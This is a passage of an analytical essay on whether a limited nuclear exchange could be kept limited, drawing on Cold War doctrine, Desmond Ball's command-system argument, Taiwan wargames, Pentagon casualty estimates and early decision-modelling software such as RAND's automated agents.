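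China's strategists have held a different view of when escalation can be controlled. Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese-language military writings and interviewed Chinese experts for "Dangerous Confidence?" (2019). The experts were confident that a conventional war with the United States would not become nuclear, but doubted that anyone could control a nuclear war once it had begun. China's plans and forces fitted these views. Its doctrine provided only for retaliation, with no clear plan for limited nuclear use, and China had no tactical nuclear weapons. It could instead put pressure on an opponent with conventional missiles, cyberattacks and attacks on satellites.

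Cunningham and Fravel also found that American experts tended to hold the opposite beliefs. They worried more about a conventional war becoming nuclear by accident, but were more confident that nuclear use could stay limited. The two sets of beliefs are dangerous in combination. Chinese commanders who feel sure that a war will stay conventional might attack a satellite that the United States needs to detect nuclear attacks. An American president might respond with one or two nuclear weapons, expecting Beijing to recognise the restraint. Chinese leaders who do not believe that nuclear war can be limited might then assume that the rest of the American arsenal will follow. These findings are several years old, and the Pentagon has since reported that China is probably seeking lower-yield warheads, so Chinese thinking may have changed.

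### An untested forecast

All these plans for limited use include a forecast of how a foreign government will react after a nuclear weapon explodes on its forces or territory. Kissinger expected it to fear all-out war, Nixon expected it to want to protect what it had left, and Russian writers expect it to consider how much damage was inflicted. The Arms Control Association objects, in *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), that there is "no guarantee" that even the smallest use would stay limited. Few supporters would claim a guarantee. They need only a good enough chance that it would stay limited, but no past war provides a case from which to estimate that chance.

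Supporters sometimes treat the Cold War as a successful trial of limited nuclear options. *The Incompleteness Theorem*, from the newsletter strategicsimplicity, credits a framework that included such options with helping the United States through it, while acknowledging that others disagree. Even if that is right, the options worked by deterring a war, so no one learned what would have happened if they had been used. Colby offers Korea, Vietnam and Ukraine as wars in which the fighting itself shaped the limits, but nobody fired a nuclear weapon in any of them. They are some reason to think that governments can keep a war conventional, but a president deciding on a limited nuclear strike would need to know whether escalation can still be contained after nuclear weapons are used.

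## What would have to hold for a nuclear exchange to stay limited

With no past nuclear exchange to learn from, the best anyone can do is ask what would have to go right and look for evidence on each point. An exchange could stay limited by luck, for instance if both governments were too shocked to go on. Actual control requires more. A leader who fires a few nuclear weapons and wants to hold the war at that level needs five things to be true of both sides for as long as the fighting lasts:

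1. Leaders survive, and can still find out what is happening and send orders.
2. Each side can tell a small attack from the start of a large one.
3. Each side reads the other's intention correctly.
4. Forces do what their leaders order, and no accident intervenes.
5. Both sides prefer stopping to continuing, and can agree on terms.

### Ball's argument about command systems

Desmond Ball made the best-known case against the first condition in "Can Nuclear War Be Controlled?" (1981), a paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. Lin (1983) condenses the paper under the same title and sets out its argument in steps.

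Ball began by comparing what different nuclear strategies require. A government that plans only massive retaliation needs a few surviving weapons and a command system that lasts long enough to send one order, so any further equipment is backup. To fight in controlled stages, a government must hit particular targets at particular times, learn what happened, and keep talking to both its own commanders and the enemy. As planners build more satellites and radio links into this second strategy, it comes to depend on most of them working, so new equipment adds options but little backup.

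He then examined each part of the American system. The president's four fixed command centres were at least as vulnerable as missile silos. The hotline to Moscow had American terminals only in those centres, so an attack on Washington would have cut the line when the two leaders most needed it. An airborne command post was harder to hit, but it had little room for staff and equipment, and it had to land eventually. Satellite sensors were so delicate that natural gas flares temporarily blinded two of them in 1975. Nuclear explosions can black out high-frequency radio, and they produce an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of radiation that can burn out electronics. Most American equipment had no protection against the pulse, and the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests ruled out a full-scale trial of its effects.

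Ball expected the Soviet Union to attack this command system deliberately, because Soviet doctrine emphasised such attacks. He estimated that 2% of Soviet warheads could leave the United States unable to respond in a coordinated, measured way. Even if the Soviets tried to spare it, explosions elsewhere would disrupt radio and damage electronics. Better engineering could not fix everything, because low-frequency radio needs large, exposed antennas, and the Soviets could cancel out most improvements at relatively little cost.

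The last step concerned how citizens and leaders would react. After heavy casualties, some citizens would demand revenge and others an end to the war. Military leaders might lobby for their own plans or quietly obstruct orders they disliked. Leaders who expected to lose contact with some of their weapons would have a reason to use them before that happened.

Ball thought the ability to fight a long series of controlled exchanges was fragile. He did not claim that a few explosions would bring down the whole system, or that the United States would be unable to retaliate. *Doubts about nuclear war abilities*, a 1980 newspaper report, quotes his institute's judgement that leaders would probably lack the information for full control after "50 to 100 nuclear detonations". Ball's argument is therefore strong against plans like PD-59, which envisaged weeks of nuclear fighting, and much weaker against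 the idea that a war could end after one or two explosions.

Other analysts went further than Ball. Ashton Carter (1985), a physicist and later defence secretary, complained that some had described the problem "in lurid detail" and even suggested that the United States might be unable to retaliate at all. He still thought the subject useful because it made planners imagine concretely how a nuclear war might unfold.

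Parts of Ball's inventory are out of date. In 1994, the United States launched the first Milstar communications satellite, which was hardened against nuclear effects. Press (2024) accepts that parts of the American system still need modernising, but sees a greater danger in the growing vulnerability of other countries' command systems. A government that fears losing its arsenal may try to protect it in ways that make accidental or unauthorised launches more likely. An American president also gains little from excellent communications if the other side's leader cannot order a halt. Bracken (2024) adds that communications are often the largest military weakness and so a prime target, though most analysts of nuclear signalling ignore this.

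### Shared sensors and links

A conventional war could damage nuclear command systems before anyone uses a nuclear weapon. Specialists call the underlying problem entanglement. The Carnegie Endowment's *Entanglement* applies the term to missiles that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear forces and their command systems.

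James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, concentrates on command systems in *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018). He gives an example in Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*. American early-warning satellites watch for nuclear attacks and also help missile defences in Europe prepare for conventional missiles. Russia might attack the satellites to get its conventional missiles through, and Washington might conclude that Russia was preparing for nuclear war.

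Acton calls this mechanism "misinterpreted warning". He also describes a "damage-limitation window". A state may hope to reduce the harm from a nuclear attack by shooting down missiles or destroying them before launch, and it needs sensors and communications for both. If it sees these systems failing, it may feel pressure to act before the window closes, even if it correctly understands why the enemy attacked the systems.

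These dangers matter for limited nuclear use because a leader would probably consider it only after days or weeks of conventional fighting. By then the opponent might have lost some of the radars and satellites it needed to count incoming missiles, which would make it hard to convince its government that a strike was small. But that government would not have to assume the worst if its submarines or mobile missiles could survive an attack and still receive orders, because it could wait until the incoming missiles had exploded and retaliate later.

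### Intentions, obedience and terms

Good sensors could show that three missiles had landed and no more were coming, but not why the attacker had stopped. The attacker might say it wanted a ceasefire, but a government preparing a larger attack would have good reason to say the same, so the message alone would be weak evidence. The opponent would have to rely on actions it could observe and that are hard to fake, such as bombers returning to base.

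The fourth condition came close to failing during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962, American ships dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, without knowing it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, later recalled that the captain thought war might have begun and ordered the torpedo readied before he calmed down. Other Soviet submariners have disputed the story.

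Locks that require a code from headquarters make an unauthorised launch less likely, but they also make weapons useless if the code cannot get through. A leader can solve that problem by giving local commanders the codes in advance. This protects the ability to retaliate, but it can also make an exchange harder to end, because commanders who lose contact with headquarters can keep fighting even when headquarters is trying to order them to stop.

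Even perfect communications would not keep the exchange limited if the two governments wanted incompatible things. Kahn thought that neither side should seek unconditional surrender and that negotiations should start at the beginning of the war. A leader who expects defeat to bring down the regime may prefer to gamble on further nuclear use rather than accept a ceasefire that everyone else considers generous. Allies may also have to accept the terms, and an ally whose land is being hit may want to stop much earlier or later than its protector.

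### How the risk builds up over several rounds

*Toward Improved Theories of Victory in Conflicts with Nuclear Armed Adversaries* (2026), from CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes an initial "agreed battle" with fixed limits, then a volatile phase in which the limits shift, and possibly a third phase of uncontrolled general war. The volatile phase could last several rounds of strike and reply, and the war would have to stay limited through each of them.

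Suppose, using invented numbers, that an exchange has four rounds and each has an 80% chance of staying limited, regardless of what happened before. The chance that the whole exchange stays limited is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If the chance for each round is 95%, the overall chance is 0.95⁴, or about 81%.

Small errors in the estimated chance of staying limited in one round grow quickly over several rounds. If that chance is *q*, the chance of staying limited through *n* rounds is *qⁿ*, and a small error in *q* changes the result by about *nqⁿ*⁻¹ times as much. For four rounds at 95%, that multiplier is about 3.4. A planner who believes the chance is 95% a round when it is 90% expects an 81% chance of avoiding general war, but the true chance is 66%. The planner puts the risk of general war at 19% instead of 34%, an underestimate of nearly half. There are no comparable cases to check the estimate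 against, and reliably telling a 90% chance from a 95% chance would take well over a hundred.

The calculation assumes that every round has the same chance of staying limited, whatever happened in earlier rounds. In a real exchange, earlier rounds would affect later ones. The correct method is to multiply together each round's chance of staying limited, given that all earlier rounds stayed limited. The overall chance could then be much higher or much lower.

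Suppose first that the only uncertainty is about the opponent's character. There is an 80% chance that the opponent will always show restraint and a 20% chance that it will respond to the first strike with everything it has. An opponent that shows restraint in the first round will also do so in every later round, so the whole exchange has the same 80% chance of staying limited as the first round. That is about twice the chance calculated by treating the rounds as independent.

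Suppose instead that each round destroys more communications and kills more people, so that the chance of keeping the exchange limited is 95% in the first round, then 90%, 80% and 60%. The chance that it stays limited through all four rounds is 41%. A planner who applied the first round's 95% to the whole war would expect 81%. Ball's argument gives reason to expect the chances to fall in this way, at least in a long exchange, but a leader who has just seen an opponent hold back might reasonably expect them to rise.

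The example also assumes that the war ends after round four. Suppose instead that each round carries a 5% risk of general war and a 25% chance of a ceasefire. If neither happens, there is another round. The chance of a ceasefire before general war is then 0.25/(0.25 + 0.05), or about 83%. If the chance of a ceasefire in each round falls to 5%, the overall chance falls to 50%. Even if both sides remain as restrained in each round as before, they are likely to fight more rounds, each of which could lead to general war.

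### Proud Prophet

Critics of limited nuclear war often cite Proud Prophet, the secret Pentagon wargame of June 1983. Most of what the public knows about it comes from people who took part. *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, an article in the US Army War College's War Room, draws mainly on Phillip Karber, who helped create the game; Paul Bracken, who chronicled it; and the journalist William Langewiesche.

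Schelling discussed the idea for the game with Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, in November 1981. He wanted senior officials to test existing war plans under the stress of a crisis. The fighting part of the game began on 13 June 1983 and ran around the clock for 12 days. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and elsewhere took part. The Blue team followed NATO's flexible response and a modified version of the real American nuclear war plan. American officials and analysts played Red, following Soviet war plans as they understood them. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made Blue's most important decisions through stand-ins, while Schelling led the umpires.

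According to these recollections, the game opened with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn. Warsaw Pact forces invaded, used chemical weapons against NATO air bases and began to break through. Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviets replied in kind. The front stabilised, but both sides went on to use larger nuclear weapons against ports and bridges, and then strategic weapons against military targets. Some of these strikes also damaged cities. The two sides explained their actions over a hotline, but neither trusted the other's explanations. Weinberger finally ordered NATO's general nuclear response, and the game ended in all-out nuclear war with about half a billion dead.

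Perhaps the most useful detail is that the leaders could still communicate by hotline, but this did not help them agree on what the strikes meant. The recollections are less clear about the crucial Soviet decision. In the sequence of events above, Red first answered the artillery shells with a similar strike, but War Room also reports Karber's view that the Soviets responded to limited strikes with massive retaliation. This leaves it uncertain whether limited use failed at once or after several chances to stop.

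The Pentagon released the official after-action report only in heavily redacted form. According to War Room, the released text omits the game's findings and their real-world implications. Any detailed account of why the players escalated therefore rests on what participants remembered, in some cases decades later.

Proud Prophet was one war game with one starting scenario. It showed that experienced officials using real plans could fail to keep a nuclear war limited, but not how often they would fail. Popular accounts often make this evidence sound much stronger than it is. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An interview with Annie Jacobsen*, Jacobsen, a journalist who wrote a book about nuclear war, says the "Proud Prophet war games" taught us that "no matter how it begins, it ends in nuclear apocalypse".

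### A wargame played 15 times

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2024) describes a war game run 15 times for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, and MIT. The scenario was a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028, and 85 human experts played the American, Chinese and Japanese commanders. The designers varied China's nuclear forces and whether American forces could attack the Chinese mainland with conventional weapons. Three games ended in what the designers called conflagration, a strategic nuclear exchange that killed hundreds of millions of people.

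In seven of the 15 games, neither side used nuclear weapons, apart from some high-altitude explosions meant to disable electronics, so three out of 15 is not the failure rate for limited nuclear use. The other eight games went as follows.

| First nuclear use | What happened next | How the game ended | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | The United States eventually accepted Chinese terms without using nuclear weapons | China kept an enclave on Taiwan | 2 |
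| China | The United States struck Chinese troops on Taiwan | China lost its foothold on the island | 1 |
| China | The United States attacked China's nuclear forces | China kept an enclave on Taiwan | 1 |
| China | The United States hit Chinese cities or military targets inside them | Conflagration | 3 |
| United States | A strike with over 1,000 warheads failed to make China give in, and China retaliated | China kept an enclave on Taiwan | 1 |

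The last game is not among the three conflagrations, but the American attack would probably have killed at least 10 million people in China almost immediately, and the exchange caused several million American civilian casualties. Most people would call that general nuclear war, which brings the total to four of the eight games. A fifth involved a large American attack on China's nuclear forces. Only three stayed small by any ordinary standard, and in two of those the United States gave in. A Chinese leader might see those two as successful escalation control, but they would offer little reassurance to an American president considering a limited strike.

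These fractions are still not probabilities. The designers wanted to see as much nuclear play as possible, so they approved every request to use nuclear weapons, without telling the players in advance. They also asked players to judge nuclear use mainly by its military value, and Cancian and colleagues think real political leaders would restrain their commanders more often. Nor did the players see any real cities destroyed.

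Some of the conditions for control were built into the game. At the end of every turn, each team could send the other a note explaining its position and offering a ceasefire on one of four sets of terms. These notes always arrived, and no submarine captain misunderstood an order. Ball would have expected a real war to be harder to stop.

The results bear on Acton's concern about shared systems. In various games, American forces sank Chinese missile submarines, disrupted satellites and hit command posts that served both nuclear and conventional forces. None of this led China to use nuclear weapons, because its players always concluded that they could still retaliate. Chinese attacks that destroyed American early-warning capabilities did not lead the American teams to consider using nuclear weapons either. This is evidence that players can tolerate such losses, though the Chinese losses were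 modest and only about a quarter of the China players were experts on the country.

The third condition fared worse. In two of the three conflagrations, the American team aimed at military facilities inside Chinese cities and justified the attacks on military grounds. The China teams saw huge civilian casualties and treated the strikes as attacks on cities. Every such attack led to a reply against American cities. The one American strike on Chinese troops in Taiwan used fewer than 10 weapons, avoided Chinese territory and ended with a Chinese withdrawal. Target choice may therefore matter a great deal, but a single success is weak support for a doctrine.

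Other Taiwan exercises have produced different patterns. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) ran two games, and in one the Chinese side hit Guam with a low-yield nuclear weapon after attacks on its mainland. In the 15-run series, mainland attacks never led a China team to seriously consider nuclear use, and no one struck Guam. CNAS's *Over the Brink* (2024) found that tactical nuclear exchanges might continue without leading to general nuclear war. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* (2026), which describes an exercise set three weeks into a war in 2030, concluded that escalation "could be contained" below a large strategic exchange, but that the nuclear fighting might be indecisive and protracted. A long regional nuclear war would have many more chances to spread.

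### The case for limits

The best reason to expect limits is that both governments would have so much to lose. After the first explosion, each would know that the next few hours could destroy its country, and neither would need to trust the other to see this. Bernard Brodie, one of the first nuclear strategists, thought governments in the Second World War could distinguish battlefield from strategic bombing, and found it "hardly self-evident" that nuclear weapons would make this harder. The Heritage Foundation (2025) also criticises the assumption that limited nuclear war is impossible, and warns that people tend to call a contingency improbable because it is unfamiliar.

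Germany and Britain both held large stocks of poison gas during the Second World War and did not use them on each other's cities or troops, which offers some support for the idea that a nuclear exchange could stay limited. But their early restraint in bombing cities collapsed within about a year. Neither case closely resembles a nuclear exchange, in which leaders might make the decisions within hours and one mistake could kill millions.

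Even if both governments prefer peace to general war, each may refuse to stop first because it thinks one more strike will make the other accept worse terms. This is the contest over shared risk that Schelling described, and both sides can lose it while hoping to avoid disaster. Fear of disaster is also less likely to restrain a leader who already expects to lose power, as many of the China teams thought would happen after a failed invasion. However, Cancian and colleagues allow that seeing a real city destroyed might persuade leaders to stop where players in a game went on.

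No test can establish how a particular leader will interpret a nuclear explosion, or what terms that leader will accept the next morning. Technical conditions are easier to check, since engineers can test whether a satellite withstands radiation and exercises can show how often orders arrive late. Alain Enthoven, a former Pentagon official, maintained that a nuclear war would have no recognisable stopping points and would become general. Cancian and colleagues concluded, more modestly, that nuclear war "cannot reliably be controlled". That would be true whether a limited strike had a 30% or an 80% chance of staying limited, and a president cannot tell from the existing evidence which figure is closer.

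## How earlier analysis and computing affected confidence in control

Officials who believed nuclear war could be kept limited could cite calculations but no past exchange. From the 1970s onwards, Pentagon analysts estimated how many people a limited attack would kill, and engineers made missiles faster to retarget. Programmers later wrote software that simulated Soviet and American leaders. If such tools increased confidence in control more than control itself, AI tools might do the same.

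### Counting the dead from a limited attack

James Schlesinger's *Strategic Forces* (1974), taken from his annual report as defence secretary, made the case for Nixon's limited options. Schlesinger wrote that Americans themselves found it hard to believe they would destroy Soviet cities after an attack on military targets that caused "relatively few civilian casualties". He argued that more selective options might allow the United States to quickly end any nuclear war short of the very largest, "before cities are struck".

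This argument depended heavily on the number of deaths. A president whose country had lost 20,000 people might reply with a small strike and seek a ceasefire, but one whose country had lost 20 million would face enormous pressure to do more. In March 1974 a Senate subcommittee asked Schlesinger what he meant by relatively few casualties, and he answered 15,000 to 25,000. According to *Casualties Due to the Blast, Heat, and Radioactive Fallout* (Daugherty, Levi and Von Hippel, 1986), he never explained where these figures came from. In September he returned with Pentagon calculations that a Soviet attack on American missile silos would kill about a million people, and an attack on bomber bases about 500,000. He contrasted these figures with the 95 to 100 million deaths he expected from an all-out attack.

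The senators asked the Office of Technology Assessment, a new congressional research agency, to check the calculations. It assembled a panel under Jerome Wiesner, the president of MIT. The panel found that the Pentagon had assumed an attack poorly designed to destroy missiles and bombers. The Pentagon had also assumed an unusually well-prepared public, with city dwellers who would know where their fallout shelters were and find 30 days of supplies there.

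The panel asked the Pentagon to repeat the calculations, assuming less shelter and warheads that exploded at ground level. A ground burst throws up soil that comes down as radioactive fallout, often far downwind, while a warhead that explodes high in the air produces much less local fallout. The panel also wanted the analysts to consider "pattern attacks" on bomber bases, in which warheads explode over the area around a base to destroy aircraft that have just taken off.

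The Pentagon sent its new estimates to the Senate in July 1975. The selection below is from an appendix to the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Civil Preparedness and Limited Nuclear War* (1976).

| Targets | Main assumptions | American deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | One airburst and one ground burst per silo; pattern attack on bomber bases; good shelter | 3.2 million |
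| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Two airbursts per silo; no pattern attack; poor shelter | 6.7 million |
| Silos, bomber bases and submarine bases | Two ground bursts per silo; pattern attack; very poor shelter | 16.3 million |
| Silos only | One airburst and one ground burst per silo, 550 kilotons each; 42% of silos destroyed | 5.6 million |
| Silos only | One airburst and one ground burst per silo, 3 megatons each; 80% of silos destroyed | 18.3 million |
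| Five military airlift bases | One 200-kiloton warhead per base | 70,000 |

Shelter seems to have greatly affected the estimated death toll. The attack in the second row uses no ground bursts against silos and hits bomber bases less heavily than the attack in the first, yet it kills twice as many people. Poorer shelter is the main change that could raise the death toll. The Pentagon's 1974 figures were therefore probably low in large part because it assumed that millions of people would reach a well-stocked shelter and stay there.

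In the estimates for silos alone, the smaller warheads would leave about 610 of the 1,054 American silos intact. The larger ones would destroy nearly twice as many silos but kill more than three times as many people. An American president would thus find it very hard to regard an attack as small if it did enough damage to be worth the risk to the attacker. William Foster, the chairman of the Arms Control Association, told the Joint Committee on Defense Production that a significant number of Minuteman missiles survived every attack the Pentagon had considered, and asked what sense such an attack would make.

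The airlift estimate is closer to Schlesinger's. Five warheads on five bases would kill 70,000 people, nearly three times his first upper figure but far below the other estimates. The revised estimates therefore put deaths in the millions for an attack on the American missile force, which most of the debate was about, but not for every limited attack.

Later estimates were higher still. *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*, in Physics Today, gives the main results of a 1979 study by Congress's researchers. An attack on missile silos alone might kill up to 20 million Americans, and the indirect and long-term effects, which no one could calculate, would matter at least as much as the immediate deaths. In 1986 Daugherty and colleagues at Princeton estimated that almost 3,000 warheads aimed at American nuclear forces would kill 13 to 34 million people. Part of the range came from a disagreement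 about how to account for fire. The standard method took the casualty rates at Hiroshima for a given blast pressure and applied them to larger weapons. A newer method assumed that fires over a city would merge and kill everyone near the centre, and it gave 1.5 to 4 times as many deaths for one-megaton airbursts.

Schlesinger's September 1974 figures for attacks on silos and bomber bases add up to about 1.5 million deaths. Over the next 12 years, estimates for broadly similar attacks rose to roughly nine to 23 times that number, mostly because analysts changed their assumptions about the attack, the weather, fire and shelter. No nuclear war had provided new data. A low death toll made restraint look more plausible, but none of these calculations covered what either government's surviving leaders would do next.

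### Faster retargeting

The first Minuteman missiles, which the United States deployed in 1962, could store only one target each. *The U.S. ICBM Force* (Builder, Kephart and Laupa, 1975), a RAND report for the Air Force, reports that Minuteman II could store eight targets and Minuteman III could store three sets, each with one target for each of its three warheads. Crews could choose quickly among the stored targets, but adding a new one was slow. Headquarters in Omaha prepared a tape, and a team took it to the silo and changed the settings at the missile. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting (REACT)*, a less authoritative source, puts the time at 16 to 24 hours for one missile and 45 days for the whole force.

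This was a serious obstacle to limited options. A president who wanted to hit three particular airfields during a crisis might find that no available missile had them in its memory. The Command Data Buffer removed much of the problem by letting crews load new targets into Minuteman III missiles from their underground launch control centres. The Department of Defense told Congress in March 1974 that crews had already reprogrammed all 50 missiles in the first squadron this way. It said the system would "greatly enhance the flexible employment" of the force and expected to finish installing it by 1978.

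Faster retargeting probably did increase actual control a little. A limited strike works only if it goes as planned and the opponent then stops fighting. As an invented example, suppose faster retargeting raises the chance of the strike going as planned from 60% to 95%, and the opponent then has a 50% chance of stopping. The chance of success rises from 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% to 0.95 × 0.5 = 47.5%. A leader who has watched exercises go well 95% of the time, and takes this as the chance of controlling the war, will overestimate that chance by a factor of two.

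Schlesinger was unlikely to make such a crude mistake, because he did not even trust the figures for missile accuracy. The Air Force tested Minuteman by firing it west from California across the Pacific, but in a war it would fly over the North Pole, where gravity, magnetism and weather would affect it differently. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine*, an official history, quotes him joking that the United States "could conduct a devastating attack on Eniwetok", the Pacific atoll near the test targets. The missiles had also never flown their full range from an ordinary operational silo. In late 1966 the Air Force tried three very short launches from silos in North Dakota, and none of the missiles took off.

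Schlesinger tried to address these doubts by asking Congress for money to launch eight Minuteman II missiles from operational silos into the Pacific. There was no comparable way to test whether Soviet leaders would stop after a limited strike. Waltensperger, who later examined the whole command system, listed a shared concept of limited war and some means of ending the fighting among the requirements for control. The Command Data Buffer could provide neither. It might even have made Soviet leaders less willing to wait, since the United States could use it to re-aim missiles within hours at targets it had initially spared.

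In the 1980s, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began trying to speed up planning as well as retargeting. Its Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment was meant to use the AI of the time to turn fresh reconnaissance data into new nuclear target plans during a war. There is little public evidence of how well it worked or whether it changed anyone's view of escalation. Its basic limitation was much the same as the Command Data Buffer's, because finding a mobile missile and assigning a weapon to it does not show how the missile's owner will respond.

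### RAND's automated leaders

In the 1980s, RAND developed software intended to represent the opponent's decisions. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which studies long-term military competition, wanted to compare many possible wars. Wargames with human players were too slow for this and hard to repeat, since a second group might play quite differently and no one could be sure why. The RAND Strategy Assessment Center therefore wrote programs, called agents, to replace the players. A Red Agent made the Soviet decisions, a Blue Agent made the American ones, and a Green Agent handled other countries. A separate model calculated the results of the fighting, and people could still take over a side.

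Experts wrote the agents' rules by hand, whereas most AI systems now learn from data. The programming language was close enough to English for a military officer to read. Paul Davis, Steven Bankes and James Kahan described the method in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games and Simulations* (1986). An agent followed a prepared war plan until something important happened, such as the collapse of a front or an enemy nuclear strike. The rules then classified the situation by the intensity of the war, the state of the fighting and the opponent's apparent intentions. Decision tables linked each combination to a choice, such as continuing, seeking an end to the war or escalating, and the agent switched to a war plan that fitted the choice. It could first test a plan in a smaller simulation, using its own side's assumptions about the opponent, which might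 be wrong.

A made-up entry in the table shows how much depended on the rules. Suppose that NATO is losing badly, no one has used nuclear weapons, and the Blue Agent's rules describe the Soviet leaders as cautious. The entry might be a small nuclear strike. If a programmer changes "cautious" to "likely to retaliate", the entry might become a ceasefire. It would change because someone typed in a different judgement about Soviet leaders, even though the battlefield was the same.

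Davis and his colleagues wrote alternative versions of the national leaders, nicknamed Sam and Ivan, with different temperaments and assumptions. They hoped that experts would read the rules behind each version, argue about them and learn which assumptions led to escalation. They did not claim that the agents could predict what real leaders would do, and they had no record of nuclear wars to test them against. If three of four Ivans backed down after a limited strike, that meant only that three of the four sets of rules led to that result, not that the real Soviet Union had a 75% chance of backing down. Running each version a thousand times would not have provided any more information about what Soviet leaders would do.

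A busy official could still have mistaken such a count for a forecast, but there is little public evidence that anyone did. Military colleges and several Pentagon offices received a later version of the system, and they seem to have been more interested in its model of conventional combat than in its political agents. The case is therefore weak evidence of whether belief in control rose or fell. It does show that programmers can write software about escalation that exposes its assumptions. That is harder with a language model, whose behaviour does not come from a list of rules that an expert can read and correct.

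### Estimating China's reactions

A more recent tool used data about events instead of hand-written rules. Reuters reported in December 2021 that the US Indo-Pacific Command, which runs American forces from the US west coast to India, had developed software to estimate how China would react to American actions, including arms sales, military activity and visits by members of Congress to places such as Taiwan. A defence official said the software calculated "strategic friction", using data from early 2020 onwards on events that had affected relations between the two countries. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defence secretary, received a briefing on it.

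Unlike a forecast of nuclear escalation, these estimates can be tested for calibration, because China's reaction to each visit or exercise soon becomes known. The Pentagon has not published the results of any such test. Even good results would apply only to peacetime, because the data covered less than two years of visits, exercises and arms sales, with no war between the two countries and no nuclear strike. A commander who came to trust the software in peacetime might still trust it in a crisis, when its record would be much less relevant.

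The tool was meant to avoid provoking China by accident, and it may well have helped. An official who saw a high estimate could postpone a naval exercise until after a sensitive visit, but one who saw a low estimate could go ahead with an exercise they would otherwise have cancelled. Outsiders don't know which happened more often or how accurate the estimates were, so they cannot tell whether the software made officials overconfident.

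### Luck and the record of past crises

Leaders can also become overconfident without any software. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, argues in "The Unbearable Lightness of Luck" (2017) that scholars and officials have overestimated how manageable nuclear crises are, partly because they have neglected luck. By luck, he means that the world avoided a nuclear explosion for reasons outside anyone's control, or even after control had failed. People who leave luck out of the history tend to describe narrow escapes as successful crisis management, and later leaders conclude from these accounts that crises can be managed.

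The Cuban missile crisis became a standard lesson in careful decision-making, although the American and Soviet leaders knew nothing at the time about the argument over a nuclear torpedo aboard the submarine B-59. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who had advised Kennedy during the crisis, later attributed the outcome to "plain dumb luck".

Getting through several crises without nuclear war is weak evidence that leaders can control them. Suppose there have been five serious nuclear crises. If leaders managed them so well that each had only a 1% chance of causing nuclear war, the chance of getting through all five is 0.99⁵, or about 95%. If leaders were mostly lucky and each crisis had a 10% chance of causing nuclear war, the chance is still 0.9⁵, or about 59%. Someone who first thought the two explanations equally likely should raise the chance that leaders were in control from 50%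 to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.59), or about 62%.

Luck and control are not always easy to separate, which is a difficulty for Pelopidas. A navy that requires several officers to agree before a launch makes it more likely that one of them will calm an angry captain, even though this may look like luck when it happens. Leaders may also leave extra time and distance between opposing forces because they know that mistakes happen. Historians who look only for near misses could underestimate these precautions, but they also cannot assume that the precautions worked. One way to find out is to ask whether a crisis would have ended differently if a particular person had been absent or a message had arrived an hour later.

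Neglecting luck is also a problem when testing software. Every crisis between nuclear powers so far has ended without a nuclear exchange, so a model tested against those cases could get a perfect score by forecasting restraint every time. Its users would learn nothing from that score about how close any of the crises came to nuclear war.

### Did the tools create the confidence?

Schlesinger announced his doctrine in January 1974, and Nixon signed NSDM-242 that month. The Pentagon's detailed casualty estimates reached the Senate only in September. Senator Clifford Case complained that the department had announced its doctrine first and considered the effects on civilians afterwards. Schlesinger already thought that nuclear war could be limited, and the low casualty estimates helped him defend the policy.

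The history of the Command Data Buffer is less straightforward because the Air Force had installed it in one squadron before Schlesinger's announcement. But officials had wanted alternatives to a single all-out attack since the early 1960s, and according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, Schlesinger looked for weapons already in development that he could adapt to his doctrine. The armed services had their own reasons to welcome limited options. Builder and colleagues thought that land-based missiles did not have a promising future if they were just one of three ways to do the same job. They considered limited strikes one of four special roles that might make the missiles more valuable than submarines or bombers.

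Analysis also gave people reasons to be less confident. In a letter printed in the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Effects of Nuclear War*, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee later wrote that the earlier review had led to "substantially improved analyses" by the Pentagon. The wargame Proud Prophet and Desmond Ball's study of command systems likewise weakened the case for controlled nuclear war.

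The new estimates of American deaths were several times higher, but they seem to have changed few minds in the Senate. In June 1974, before the review, senators voted 49 to 37 against Thomas McIntyre's attempt to block more accurate and powerful missile warheads. McIntyre tried again in the summer of 1975, when he had a copy of the new estimates and persuaded the Senate to discuss them in a secret session. He lost 52 to 42, and his share of the vote rose from 43% to 45%. The comparison is rough because there was an election between the votes, the two proposals were not identical, and Senator Henry Jackson also used the secret session to present new intelligence about Soviet weapons.

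Former officials also continued to disagree. Foster told the Joint Committee on Defense Production in 1976 that the doctrine created an "illusion" of control and so made nuclear war more likely. Paul Nitze, a former deputy defence secretary, told the same committee that he could imagine Soviet leaders attacking military targets while sparing cities if they thought war was unavoidable. But he expected them to remember that any war might escalate. In 1980 Carter signed PD-59, which included plans for weeks of controlled nuclear fighting.

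*How One Decision Maker Triggered the End of the World*, published in the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Public Interest Report* in November 1975, is a short story about how low casualty estimates might lead to disaster. The Pentagon calculates that an attack on Soviet missiles aimed at Europe would not kill too many Russians. It plans to tell Moscow that the attack is limited, and thinks the Soviet Union might not escalate. The war destroys every major city in Europe and both superpowers. The generals have seen wargames in which such options escalate, but the president has not. The story proves nothing about real presidents, but it makes the useful point that warnings from wargames will not restrain a leader who never sees them.

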